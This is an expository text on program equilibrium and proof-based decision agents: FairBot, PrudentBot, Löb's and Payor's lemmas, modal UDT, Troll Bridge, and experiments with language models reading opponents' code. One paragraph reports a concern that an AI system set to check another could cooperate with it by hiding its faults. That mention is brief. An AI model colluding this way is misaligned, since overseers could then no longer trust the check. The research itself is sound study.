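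The modal logic GL now gives the result of every match. In this table ⊤ stands for a trivially true sentence.

| Opponent | First test | Second test | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | □⊥ | ⊤ | defects |
| CooperateBot | ⊤ | □□⊥ | defects |
| FairBot | □FB(PB) | ⊤ | cooperates |
| PrudentBot | □PB(PB) | ⊤ | cooperates |

DefectBot fails the first test, because PA does not prove ⊥. CooperateBot passes the first test but fails the second. The second test requires PA to prove ¬□⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥, so PrudentBot would cooperate only if □□⊥ were true.

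FairBot passes the second test because ¬FB(DB) is equivalent to ¬□⊥, so the test requires PA to prove ¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥. PrudentBot's rule then reduces to PB(FB) ↔ □FB(PB), and FairBot's rule gives FB(PB) ↔ □PB(FB). These are the same two conditions as for a pair of FairBots, so both programs cooperate. PrudentBot passes its own second test in the same way. The first test then gives PB(PB) ↔ □PB(PB), another Henkin sentence, so PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates with its copy.

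### Running both searches in PA

Suppose PrudentBot ran both searches in PA. This variant would also cooperate with DefectBot exactly when □⊥ holds, meaning that PA proves a contradiction. To cooperate with its own copy, it would need a PA proof that the copy defects against DefectBot, which amounts to a PA proof of ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. If PA is consistent, no such proof exists, so the second test fails and the variant defects against itself.

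The variant also defects against FairBot, for the same reason. FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA cannot prove this because it cannot rule out that FairBot finds a proof that DefectBot cooperates. More generally, PA never proves that a search for a PA proof fails, so the variant cannot prove that a program defects if the program does so only because its search fails.

Using PA+1 for both searches does not help. The program would then cooperate with DefectBot only if PA+1 proves ⊥, so for the program to pass its own second test, PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency.

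| First search | Second search | What the second search must prove about a copy | Result against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | PA+1 | PA is consistent | both cooperate |
| PA | PA | PA is consistent | both defect |
| PA+1 | PA+1 | PA+1 is consistent | both defect |

So PrudentBot's second search must use a theory that proves the first search's theory is consistent. PA+Con(PA) is the simplest extension of PA that does this. Barasz and colleagues note that the second search could also use a much higher theory PA+n, which would let PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it less safe.

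Adding Con(PA) as an axiom changes what this program does, even though the programmer was already certain of Con(PA). It raises the outcome from 1 point each to 2 points each, with the code otherwise the same.

Some test like the second one is unavoidable, even though DefectBot has nothing to do with the match. Suppose a program X decides only on the basis of what PA can prove about whether its opponent cooperates with X. If PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves □X(FB), and therefore that FairBot cooperates with X. X then can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, because PA proves that both cooperate with it, so X cooperates with CooperateBot too. To treat the two differently, X has to consider how they behave towards a third program.

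### Modal agents and the lack of a best one

FairBot, PrudentBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot are all what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent decides what to do using a formula of GL about whether its opponent cooperates with it and with certain simpler modal agents. Every mention of the opponent's actions in the formula must be inside a box. The fixed-point theorem then determines the result of every match, and LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a Haskell program that calculates it.

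Modal agents respond only to behaviour. If PA proves that two programs treat every opponent the same way, then every modal agent treats those two programs the same way. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it defects against a rewritten copy of itself.

Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "best" for judging whether PrudentBot is the best modal agent. No program can do as well as possible against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any behavior. TrollBot, for instance, cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with *DefectBot*. For any two modal agents that behave differently towards some modal agent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

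One might reply that nobody would bother to write TrollBot. WaitFairBot is harder to dismiss, since it is willing to cooperate with anyone who can be shown to cooperate with it. There is one version for each number K, defined by

W(X) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(W)),

where □ᴷ means K boxes in a row. The second half of the rule means that PA+K proves that X cooperates. The first half is Con(PA+K), which is true, so it never actually stops WaitFairBot from cooperating. It only makes WaitFairBot's cooperation harder to prove, because any such proof must also establish Con(PA+K), and that takes at least PA+(K+1).

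FairBot searches only for PA proofs, so it never finds a proof that WaitFairBot cooperates, and both defect. A stronger FairBot that uses PA+(K+1) cooperates with this version of WaitFairBot, but not with the next one. Barasz and colleagues state that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough, though they omit the full proof because of its length. Strengthening the axioms therefore lets FairBot cooperate with more agents each time, but no PA+n is enough for all of them.

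### What "unexploitable" depends on

FairBot's safety depends on PA being sound, not just consistent. A FairBot that used PA+¬Con(PA), which is consistent but proves a falsehood, could be exploited by an opponent that searches for a PA proof of ⊥, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. PA+¬Con(PA) proves that this opponent cooperates, so the FairBot cooperates and gets 0. The opponent finds no proof of ⊥, so it defects and gets 3.

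The false theorem here is a Σ1 sentence, and Con(PA) does not guarantee that the Σ1 sentences PA proves are true. Consistency is enough if the opponent is certain to answer within a fixed number of steps, as it was for the goals with a deadline in the previous section.

PA also cannot prove in general that FairBot is unexploitable. For an opponent X, that claim is FB(X) → X(FB), which is equivalent to □X(FB) → X(FB). By Löb's theorem, which also lets two FairBots cooperate, PA proves this only if it proves that X cooperates with FairBot. An agent using PA therefore cannot prove that FairBot is safe against an unknown opponent. Two FairBots don't need this guarantee to cooperate, because each acts on a proof without first proving that its proofs are reliable.

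### Proofs of limited length

No real program can search through infinitely many proofs. Let FairBot*ₖ* be the program that looks at every proof of up to k characters and cooperates if one of them proves that its opponent cooperates. This program always gives an answer, but two such programs could fail to cooperate if the proof that Löb's theorem provides were always slightly longer than k.

Critch proved that this does not happen when k is large. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters". His bounded version of Löb's theorem concerns a formula p(k) and a function f that sets the length limit:

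If PA proves □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, then PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold, provided f grows fast enough.

How fast f must grow depends on how many characters it takes to write down k, which is about log k in binary, and how many it takes to prove that a proof exists. Let E(n) be the number of characters needed to prove that a sentence has an n-character proof, when it has one. Then f(k) must grow faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. Critch estimates that E(n) is roughly proportional to n in proof systems designed for easy checking, in which case f only has to grow faster than log k. For FairBot*ₖ*, the limit is f(k) = k, which is far more than enough.

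The proof follows Löb's, but also keeps track of proof lengths, measured in characters. It uses a length limit g(k) that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) grows more slowly than f(k). The diagonal lemma, adapted to formulas with a variable, gives a formula L(k) equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".

1. Suppose L(k) has a proof that short. For large k, it can be combined with a proof that it exists to give a proof of p(k) within f(k) characters.
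2. By the hypothesis of the theorem, p(k) is then true. This establishes L(k) for all large k.
3. The argument so far is a single proof about all large k, so its length is fixed. Applying it to one particular k adds only about log k characters.
4. For large k, this is less than g(k). So L(k) does have a short enough proof, and p(k) follows.

The third step explains why the two programs don't run out of space. One general argument covers all large limits, so the programs never have to write out the first's reasoning about the second's reasoning about the first, and so on up to the limit. Applying the argument with a limit of a billion characters takes only slightly more text than with a limit of a million.

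Two programs can also cooperate when they have different limits or completely different code. Critch requires each program to cooperate whenever it can find a proof, within its limit, that its opponent cooperates. Each limit is a basic limit plus an allowance that increases with the length of the opponent's code. If E is roughly proportional to n, the allowance only has to grow slightly faster than that length. Any two such programs cooperate once their basic limits are large enough.

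The theorem limits the length of the proof but not the time needed to find it. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so checking all of them soon becomes impractical. A real program would need a better way to search, or someone could give it the proof to check.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) defined a specific proof system for such programs and checked the theory in Lean 4. They call the bounded version of FairBot "DupocBot", short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They also settled how DupocBot plays against CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. Critch, Dennis and Russell had left this question open.

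Suppose both programs have the same limit on proof length and the proof system treats the two actions alike. Swapping the programs and the actions then turns a proof that CupodBot cooperates into an equally long proof that DupocBot defects, and vice versa. If either proof were short enough to find, both would be. DupocBot would then find the proof that CupodBot cooperates and cooperate itself, contradicting the proof that it defects. This can't happen in a sound system, so neither search succeeds. Each program takes its default action, with DupocBot defecting and CupodBot cooperating.

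Duclaux and colleagues think cooperation between programs is sometimes undesirable. If one AI system is supposed to check another, they could cooperate by hiding each other's faults. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, giving each program more information about its opponent increased both the amount of cooperation possible in equilibrium and the amount that survived in a simulated population where successful programs became more common.

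### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a way to prove cooperation that avoids Löb's theorem altogether. His lemma, which Andrew Critch presented in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, is:

If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | propositional logic |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | conditions 1 and 2, applied to line 1 |
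| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | the hypothesis |
| 4 | □x → x | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | condition 1, applied to line 4 |
| 6 | x | lines 3 and 5 |

The proof uses neither a self-referential sentence nor condition 3, that □φ implies □□φ. Line 4 is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so we could apply that theorem there to get x. Payor's lemma reaches x directly because its hypothesis implies x whenever □x → x is provable, not only when x is provable.

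*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* explains the lemma by letting x mean "everyone in the group cooperates". The group is trustworthy, in a narrow sense, if it cooperates whenever it can prove that it will (□x → x). By the lemma, a group that cooperates if it can prove that it is trustworthy does cooperate.

Each member can do its part independently. Suppose three agents use proof systems that may differ but all extend PA. Each agent cooperates if its own system proves "if all three systems prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone cooperates". So if all three agents find such a proof, everyone cooperates. That conditional is the hypothesis of the lemma, with the box now meaning provability in all three systems, so the lemma implies that everyone cooperates. Critch counts about six lines of logic for this approach, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

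A reader of the post worried that such an agent might cooperate just because it could prove that no proof of cooperation exists, since an implication is true when its premise is false. This can't happen with agents that use PA, because PA never proves ¬□φ for any φ.

For two agents using PA, Payor's approach produces no new behaviour. Suppose a program cooperates exactly when PA proves "if I provably cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". Let A mean that this program cooperates and B that its opponent does, so that A ↔ □(□A → B). If PA proves B, it also proves □A → B, so □B implies A. Conversely, A is equivalent to a boxed sentence, so by condition 3 it implies □A and then □□A. Together with □(□A → B), this gives □B. So A is equivalent to □B, which is FairBot's rule.

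The lemma becomes more useful when the box means something other than proof. It holds in every normal modal logic, as *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out, because it uses only conditions 1 and 2. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* notes that Löb's theorem fails for beliefs held with high probability, so the FairBot argument fails for them too. *Comparing Payor & Löb*, a 2025 post, adds that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is too sensitive to the strength of the proof systems. If an agent is confident that two systems are sound, it should hardly matter which one it uses, yet this choice can decide whether the agents cooperate, as with the versions of PrudentBot above. The post regards Payor's lemma as a better starting point for agents that reason under uncertainty, but does not give a decision procedure for them.

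### Programs that read code without proving anything

A program can also simulate its opponent without looping forever. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes programs that usually simulate their opponent and respond to the result, but with some small probability act without simulating. If that probability is 5%, a chain of simulations ends after about 20 levels on average. These programs are much easier to run than FairBot, but they can be exploited when they act without simulating.

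Recent work uses language models to read the opponent's code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls them "approximate interpreters" and presents this as a practical form of program equilibrium. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models understand such code by asking whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time when the programs' class names were hidden and about 84% when all names were scrambled. This question is easier than FairBot's because the opponent's behaviour does not depend on the model's answer.

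Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other. After every ten rounds, the agents could read the opponent's last program and rewrite their own. Their programs inspected the opponent's code most at the start, and later relied mainly on the history of play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they moved towards variants of Tit-for-Tat, which copies the opponent's last move. So these agents cooperated largely because the game was repeated, whereas two FairBots cooperate in a single round. In a simulation of evolution, populations of agents told to cooperate were stable, but so were populations told to deceive.

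*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses strategies written in English instead of code. One player reads the other's strategy, then decides whether to split a sum of money or keep it all. Glass used a language model to determine what each strategy implies, and tested nine strategies in all 81 ordered pairings, including each against itself. Mirror, which shares exactly when the other player would share with it, won by a very small margin.

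Mirror is roughly FairBot written in English, without the requirement for a proof. When it meets its own copy, its rule allows it either to share the money or to keep it. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, chose sharing. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with 79 and 78 of the judge's 81 decisions, respectively. Glass attributes the choice to the judging model, since Mirror's text doesn't determine it. FairBot's rule does lead it to cooperate with its own copy, because the rule requires a proof that the copy will cooperate and Löb's theorem supplies one.

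## Whether stronger axioms make a proof-based agent choose better

Löb's theorem lets FairBot prove that its copy will cooperate. But when an agent is choosing alone between two options, the theorem can yield a proof that leads it to pick the worse one.

### Five dollars or ten

An agent can take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill. It knows its own program, and it knows that it gets whatever it takes. Suppose the program follows this rule:

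The agent takes the 5 if PA proves, for some numbers x > y, that if the agent takes the 5, it gets x, and if it takes the 10, it gets y. Otherwise it takes the 10.

The true amounts are 5 and 10, and 5 is not greater than 10, so the rule looks safe. But let φ be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose PA proves φ.
2. Since 5 > 0, the agent takes the 5.
3. The agent gets 5, so the first half of φ is true. It does not take the 10, so the second half is true as well, because an implication with a false premise is true.

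PA can carry out this argument from the agent's program, so it proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ, and the agent takes the 5.

The agent does not take the 10, so "if I take the 10, I get 0" is true, and so is "if I take the 10, I get a million". PA has therefore proved nothing false, but the agent wrongly treats such a sentence as information about what would happen if it took the 10. Researchers call proofs like this one spurious. The argument never uses the value of the second bill, so the agent takes whichever bill its rule requires a proof for, however much the other is worth.

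A differently worded rule can have the same problem. The LessWrong post *consequentialist formal systems* considers an agent that does an action *a* if it can prove "if I do *a*, I get u, and I get at most u". If the agent does a bad action for whatever reason, u is exactly what it gets, so the sentence is true and justifies the bad action.

Spurious proofs can also arise without Löb's theorem. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein consider three actions, High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1. A procedure searches for proofs to find the best action available to a program that always chooses Low. PA proves that this program does not choose Med, so it also proves "if the program chooses Med, the result is 3". If the procedure considers Med before High, it recommends Med. The same problem can arise whenever PA proves that an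 agent will not take some action.

### The chicken rule

One remedy is to make sure that PA never proves that the agent will not take a given action. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks each action *a* and does *a* if PA proves that it won't. Vladimir Slepnev called this "playing chicken with the universe".

The agent never carries out the threat. If PA proved that the agent will not do some action, the agent would do the first such action on its list, and PA would have proved a falsehood. PA is sound, so it never proves that the agent will not do an action on the list.

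The chicken rule corrects the agent's choice between the two bills. PA proves "if I take the 10, I get 10" directly from the set-up. If it also proved "if I take the 10, I get 0", it would prove that the agent does not take the 10, since the agent cannot get two different amounts. The rule excludes such a proof. Step 2 of the Löb argument fails because, given a proof of φ, the agent would take the 10 (unless PA were inconsistent), which would make φ false.

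As a result, PA cannot prove which action the agent takes. A proof that it takes the 10 would also show that it does not take the 5, and the agent would then take the 5. So for each action, PA has a model in which the agent does it. If the agent does not really do the action, that model is nonstandard, and the agent does the action there only because the model contains a "proof" that it won't. The strange features of these models matter because the agent judges each action by what happens in them.

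### A proof that splits on consistency

Nisan (2012), in *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, works out an agent of this kind in detail, following Slepnev. The agent is a formula of arithmetic, because no program can decide in general whether a proof exists. It has to cooperate or defect, and it uses the first of these rules that applies:

1. If PA proves that it cooperates, it defects.
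2. If PA proves that it defects, it cooperates.
3. If PA proves, for some x > y, that cooperating gives it x and defecting gives it y, it cooperates.
4. Otherwise, it defects.

Two copies play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets −1. Nisan first used Löb's theorem to show that the copies cooperate. Slepnev commented that the theorem should not be necessary, and Nisan later found a proof without it. In this proof, PA considers three cases:

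| Case | What the copies do |
|---|---|
| PA is inconsistent | both defect |
| PA is consistent, but PA+Con(PA) is not | both cooperate |
| PA+Con(PA) is consistent | both do the same thing |

In the first case PA proves everything, so rule 1 applies to both copies.

In the second case, PA proves its own inconsistency. PA also proves, from the first case, that both copies defect if PA is inconsistent. So PA proves that they defect, and by rule 2 they cooperate.

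In the third case neither chicken rule applies. If rule 1 applied, there would be a proof that the copy cooperates. PA could also prove that rule 1 makes the copy defect, so PA would be inconsistent. If rule 2 applied, there would be a proof that the copy defects. PA+Con(PA) could then show that rule 1 does not apply and that rule 2 makes the copy cooperate, so PA+Con(PA) would be inconsistent. A copy can therefore cooperate only by rule 3. Cooperating gives 1 or −1 and defecting gives 2 or 0, so rule 3 favors cooperating only when x = 1 and y = 0. A proof of those payoffs also proves that the two choices match, and the other copy can use the same proof, so if one copy cooperates, both do.

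PA has now proved that the choices match in every case, so cooperating gives 1 and defecting gives 0. Since PA and PA+Con(PA) are in fact consistent, both copies reach rule 3 and cooperate.

These agents search only for PA proofs, without assuming Con(PA). PA can't prove that PA+Con(PA) is consistent, but it can prove what follows if it is and what follows if it isn't, which is enough when all the cases lead to the same conclusion. PrudentBot needed Con(PA) as an axiom because it had to prove that one particular search fails.

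Nisan also checked the case where the two actions' payoffs are swapped. Both copies then defect, which is now the better joint outcome. So the agent with the chicken rule, unlike the one without it, does not simply take whichever action needs a proof.

### Modal UDT

Slepnev later found a simpler design, based on updateless decision theory (UDT), that has no explicit chicken rule. Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky arrived at UDT independently. A UDT agent works out what would follow if its decision procedure gave a particular answer, including the effects on any copies or predictions of that procedure.

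Slepnev's *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals* gives the simplest example. Somebody offers an agent chocolate. Let A mean that the agent answers yes and U that it gets the chocolate. Suppose first that it gets the chocolate exactly when it answers yes, so U ↔ A. The agent answers yes exactly when it can prove that yes leads to chocolate, so A ↔ □(A → U). Since A → U is provable, the agent answers yes and gets the chocolate. Now suppose that it gets the chocolate exactly when it answers no, so U ↔ ¬A. The agent's rule becomes A ↔ □¬A, which makes A equivalent to □⊥. Because PA is consistent, the agent answers no and again gets the chocolate, but this time PA cannot prove that it does.

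Modal UDT extends this rule to any finite number of actions and outcomes. It starts with the best outcome, goes through the actions in a fixed order, and takes the first one for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome". If there is no such action, it moves on to the next-best outcome, and so on down to the worst. If every search fails, it takes the first action in the order. This procedure can be written in GL, so a program can work out what the agent does, as with FairBot and PrudentBot.

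In a discussion of *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, the post that introduced this version, Slepnev wrote that he could no longer remember why the chicken rule was needed. The order of the searches already serves a similar purpose. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take *a*. Then PA also proves that *a* leads to the best outcome, so one of the searches in the first round succeeds. PA is sound, so the agent cannot take *a*. It therefore takes another action that PA proves leads to the best outcome, and that proof is also correct. Spurious proofs can therefore exist only if the agent gets the best outcome anyway.

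Such harmless spurious proofs do occur. If modal UDT considers the 10-dollar bill first, it immediately proves that taking the 10 leads to 10 dollars, and takes it. PA proves that this happens, so it proves that the agent does not take the 5, and hence that taking the 5 would also lead to 10 dollars. This last proof does not affect the choice. The example shows that PA can sometimes prove what modal UDT does, which it cannot do for an agent with an explicit chicken rule.

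The agent does not need to be told which parts of the world depend on its choice. In Newcomb's problem, a perfect predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. A second box always contains a thousand dollars. Modal UDT can prove that taking only the opaque box leads to a million dollars, because the prediction is equivalent to the agent's choice. It cannot prove that any action leads to more.

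### How consistency axioms improve the choice

Modal UDT acts only on what it can prove, so its axioms matter. Suppose a prize is in box 1 if PA is consistent and in box 2 otherwise. The agent considers box 1 first in each round. If PA were inconsistent, its first proof search would succeed and it would take box 1. PA can prove this, so PA can also prove that if the agent takes box 2, PA is consistent and box 2 is empty.

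| Search in PA | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| box 1 → prize | fails | PA would prove Con(PA) |
| box 2 → prize | fails | the agent would take box 2 and PA would be wrong about the prize |
| box 1 → no prize | fails | the agent would take box 1 and PA would be wrong about the prize |
| box 2 → no prize | succeeds | if the agent takes box 2, PA is consistent |

So modal UDT takes the empty box. If it searches for proofs in PA+Con(PA) instead, its first search succeeds, because PA+Con(PA) proves that the prize is in box 1.

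Fallenstein proved that modal UDT can do as well as possible on every fair problem if it has suitable true axioms. A problem is fair if GL proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. The outcome then depends only on the action, not on how the agent chose it. Both the box problem and Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor are fair.

In Fallenstein's original proof, the added axiom lists the true outcome of each action. The agent can then prove that the best action leads to the best outcome, so its search succeeds there if not earlier. If it succeeds earlier, the outcome it finds is at least as good, and the agent gets that outcome because the axioms are true.

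An axiom like this contains the answer to the problem, much as Turing's listings of axioms did. In a comment on *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, LaVictoire pointed out a simplification, worked out by Fallenstein and Herreshoff. The outcome of each action can be written with only ⊥, connectives and boxes, and every true sentence of this kind is a theorem of some PA+n. So for every fair problem there is a number n such that modal UDT does as well as possible with the axioms of PA+n, or of any later theory in the sequence. It needs only a strong enough statement of consistency, not axioms about the problem itself. In the box problem, n = 1 is enough.

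The post itself proves that modal UDT does at least as well on a fair problem as any other decision procedure written in GL, provided that modal UDT's axioms can prove which action the other procedure takes and what outcome it gets. Then fairness lets the agent prove that it would get the same outcome by taking the same action.

### No theory in the sequence is enough for every fair problem

The required n depends on the problem. For any decision procedure T written in GL, one can construct an "evil" problem in which T can't get the best outcome. An agent gets the second-best outcome if it takes the action T would take in this same problem, and the best outcome if it takes a different action.

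The problem is fair, because two agents that take the same action always get the same outcome. T can only get the second-best outcome, while a trivial agent that always takes some other action gets the best. If T is modal UDT with the axioms of PA+n, then by Fallenstein's theorem some stronger version does as well as possible on this problem. The stronger version can prove what T does, so it does something else, but there is a different evil problem for the stronger version.

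This may not count as a mistake by T. T does worse than another agent, but it could not have done better by acting differently, because the problem is defined to compute whatever action T takes and penalize it. The evil problems therefore rule out an agent that beats all others on every problem, which is a stronger requirement than choosing the best action available.

### Rewards for being predictable

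The optimality theorem does not apply when the outcome depends on what PA can prove about the agent. Consider two problems with the same two actions, *a* and *b*. The agent gets the good outcome in the first problem exactly when PA proves that it does *a*, and in the second exactly when PA proves that it does *b*. An agent that always does *a* succeeds in the first problem, and one that always does *b* succeeds in the second.

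No decision procedure written in GL succeeds in both problems. Such a procedure can refer to the problem only inside boxes. PA can prove that if PA were inconsistent, every boxed sentence would be true and the procedure would do the same thing in both problems. So if PA also proved that the procedure does *a* in the first problem and *b* in the second, PA would prove its own consistency.

Stronger axioms for the agent don't help, because a search for proofs in PA+n can also be written with PA's provability operator, the box. The agent may know which problem it faces and what it should do, but the difficulty is that PA must be able to prove that the agent will do it.

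### Why PA+100 cannot always predict the agent

Perhaps the predictor should be stronger than the agent. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* tests this idea on escalating modal UDT, a version of modal UDT whose nth search uses PA+n. In ordinary modal UDT, a later search can't use the fact that an earlier one failed, because PA cannot prove such failures. In the escalating version, each search can assume that the theories used before it are consistent.

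LaVictoire conjectured that a predictor using PA+m would always predict this agent correctly in simple problems if m was larger than the number of searches the agent makes. He also conjectured that the agent would then choose the best action available to an agent that the predictor predicts correctly. Both conjectures are false, even if the agent makes only a few searches and the predictor uses PA+100.

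In the first counterexample, action β pays 5. Action α pays 10 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes β, and otherwise pays 0. The agent searches as follows:

1. PA+1 does not prove that α leads to 10. If it did, the agent would take α, and PA+100 would have to prove the falsehood that it takes β.
2. PA+2 does not prove that β leads to 10, since β pays 5.
3. PA+3 does not prove that α leads to 5, since α pays 10 or 0.
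4. PA+4 proves that β leads to 5, so the agent takes β.

The second and third failures depend on the agent's inability to refute its own actions, as described above.

PA+100 seems strong enough to follow all this, but it does not prove that the agent takes β. Like PA+1, it has a model M in which the sentence asserting its own inconsistency is true. That sentence is Σ1, so it implies its own provability in PA, and the following sentences are all true in M:

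- PA proves that PA+100 is inconsistent.
- PA proves that PA+100 proves that the agent takes β, since an inconsistent theory proves everything.
- PA proves that α leads to 10.
- The agent's first search succeeds, so it takes α.

M satisfies every axiom of PA+100, but in M the agent takes α. PA+100 therefore does not prove that it takes β.

In the chain of worlds, the agent takes α at worlds 0 to 101 and β from world 102 onwards, so PA+102 is the first theory in the sequence that predicts its choice. If the problem referred to PA+102 instead, that theory would fail in the same way.

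The second counterexample swaps the two outcomes of α, which now yields 0 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes β and 10 otherwise. The agent first searches for a proof in PA+1 that α yields 10. There is none, because PA+1 cannot rule out its own inconsistency. If PA+1 were inconsistent, the search would succeed and the agent would take α, but PA+100 would prove everything, including that the agent takes β, so α would yield 0. The agent ends up taking β, as PA+100 proves, and gets 5. An agent that always takes α gets 10, because PA+100 does not prove that it takes β.

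The post suggests a predictor that uses PA plus all true Π1 sentences. This would work because each of the agent's searches either succeeds or fails. If a search succeeds, a true Σ1 sentence says so, and PA can prove it. If it fails, a true Π1 sentence says so, and that sentence is an axiom. But no machine can recognise the axioms of this theory.

### Troll Bridge

In Troll Bridge, an agent fails because it proves that a safe action would be disastrous, whereas in the earlier problems it often failed because it could not prove enough. Sam Eisenstat discovered the problem and presented it without the troll story in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge* made it better known.

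An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as relying on an unsound logic. In the basic version, crossing gives +10 if PA is consistent and −10 if it isn't, and staying gives 0. The agent crosses if PA proves that crossing gives +10, and otherwise stays.

Let C mean that the agent crosses. "Crossing gives +10" is then equivalent to C → ¬□⊥, and the agent's rule is C ↔ □(C → ¬□⊥).

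| PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|
| C → □(C → ¬□⊥) | the agent crosses only if it has this proof |
| C → □C | C is equivalent to a boxed sentence, so condition 3 applies |
| C → □¬□⊥ | the two lines above and condition 2 |
| □¬□⊥ → □⊥ | Gödel's second theorem, proved inside PA |
| C → □⊥ | the two lines above |

PA proves that if the agent crosses, PA is inconsistent and the bridge explodes. The agent therefore stays and gets 0, although PA is consistent and an agent that simply crossed would get 10.

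Demski gives a similar argument for an agent that compares everything it can prove about each action. Suppose PA proves that crossing gives −10. If the agent crosses anyway, it must also have a proof that crossing gives 0 or +10. PA then proves two incompatible payoffs, so PA is inconsistent and the bridge explodes. So if PA proves that crossing gives −10, crossing does give −10, and by Löb's theorem PA proves that it does. The five-and-ten argument worked the same way, but the chicken rule does not stop this one.

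### Is the agent's reasoning wrong?

Demski objects that the agent is certain the bridge would explode if it crossed, when it should be uncertain. The agent also reasons as if it could make PA inconsistent by crossing. He does not object to the decision itself, since the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and an agent limited to PA proofs can never establish that.

A reader replied that the argument sounds sane in ordinary language: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means I have proved that I am consistent, so I am inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Demski agreed that this is a fair summary but thought it a bad way to evaluate an action. He compared it to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves, but decides it is a mistake because only poor players put their queen in danger and a poor player would bungle the next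 moves. The sacrifice looks bad only because the player has already decided that making it would be a sign of incompetence.

Eisenstat locates the error in the first line of the table, where the argument goes from the agent's action back to the proof search that caused it. This is valid logic, but we don't usually work out the consequences of an action this way. In a causal model, we would set the action by hand, cut its links to its causes, and follow only its effects. Nobody has a satisfactory way of doing this for logical facts, such as what a given program outputs.

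Proof length does not always distinguish spurious consequences from genuine ones. Scott Garrabrant had conjectured that if PA has a short proof that φ implies ψ, and only much longer proofs that φ implies not-ψ, then ψ is a genuine consequence of φ. Eisenstat's example refutes this conjecture. If the agent looks only at proofs up to length n, there is a proof that crossing is disastrous whose length grows only like log n. Every proof that crossing gives +10 is longer than n, since otherwise the agent would find it and cross.

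The case against the agent is stronger when the agent can weigh risks. Demski considers an agent that assigns probabilities to its own actions, giving probability 0 to anything that can be disproved in its logic. Under a version of the chicken rule, the agent crosses if it assigns crossing probability 0. Otherwise it picks the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays if the expected payoffs are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

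Suppose the agent can prove that crossing gives −10. Then crossing has the lower expected payoff, so the agent would cross only because of the chicken rule, and the bridge would explode. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing gives −10, so it stays. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point and success still gained it 10, because it is certain of the explosion. An agent that gave its own consistency any reasonable probability should take that risk.

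Learning from experience does not solve the problem if the troll also punishes random exploration. Demski describes an agent that uses logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to sentences before proving them. The agent may cross safely for a long time, then discover the Löbian proof and never cross again. An agent that learns only from rewards and does no logical reasoning can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough.

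Dropping the chicken rule would bring back the spurious proofs it was meant to prevent, and Demski considers those much more common than troll bridges. In his view, somebody might find a better account of what would follow from an action the agent does not take, or we might have to accept that agents are vulnerable to this kind of problem.

### Crossing with PA+Con(PA)

Stronger axioms help if the troll's test stays the same. Suppose the troll still checks whether PA is consistent, but the agent searches for proofs in PA+Con(PA). That theory has ¬□⊥ as an axiom, so it proves C → ¬□⊥, and the agent crosses and gets 10.

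Suppose the troll instead checks PA+1, the theory the agent actually uses, and let □₁ mean provability in PA+1. The bridge explodes if □₁⊥ is true, and the agent's rule is C ↔ □₁(C → ¬□₁⊥). Every line of the table above still holds with □₁ in place of □, because PA+1 satisfies the same three conditions. So the agent proves that the bridge would explode if it crossed, and it doesn't cross.

| Agent's theory | Theory the troll tests | Agent | Payoff |
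|---|---|---|---|
| PA | PA | stays | 0 |
| PA+1 | PA | crosses | 10 |
| PA+1 | PA+1 | stays | 0 |
| PA+2 | PA+1 | crosses | 10 |

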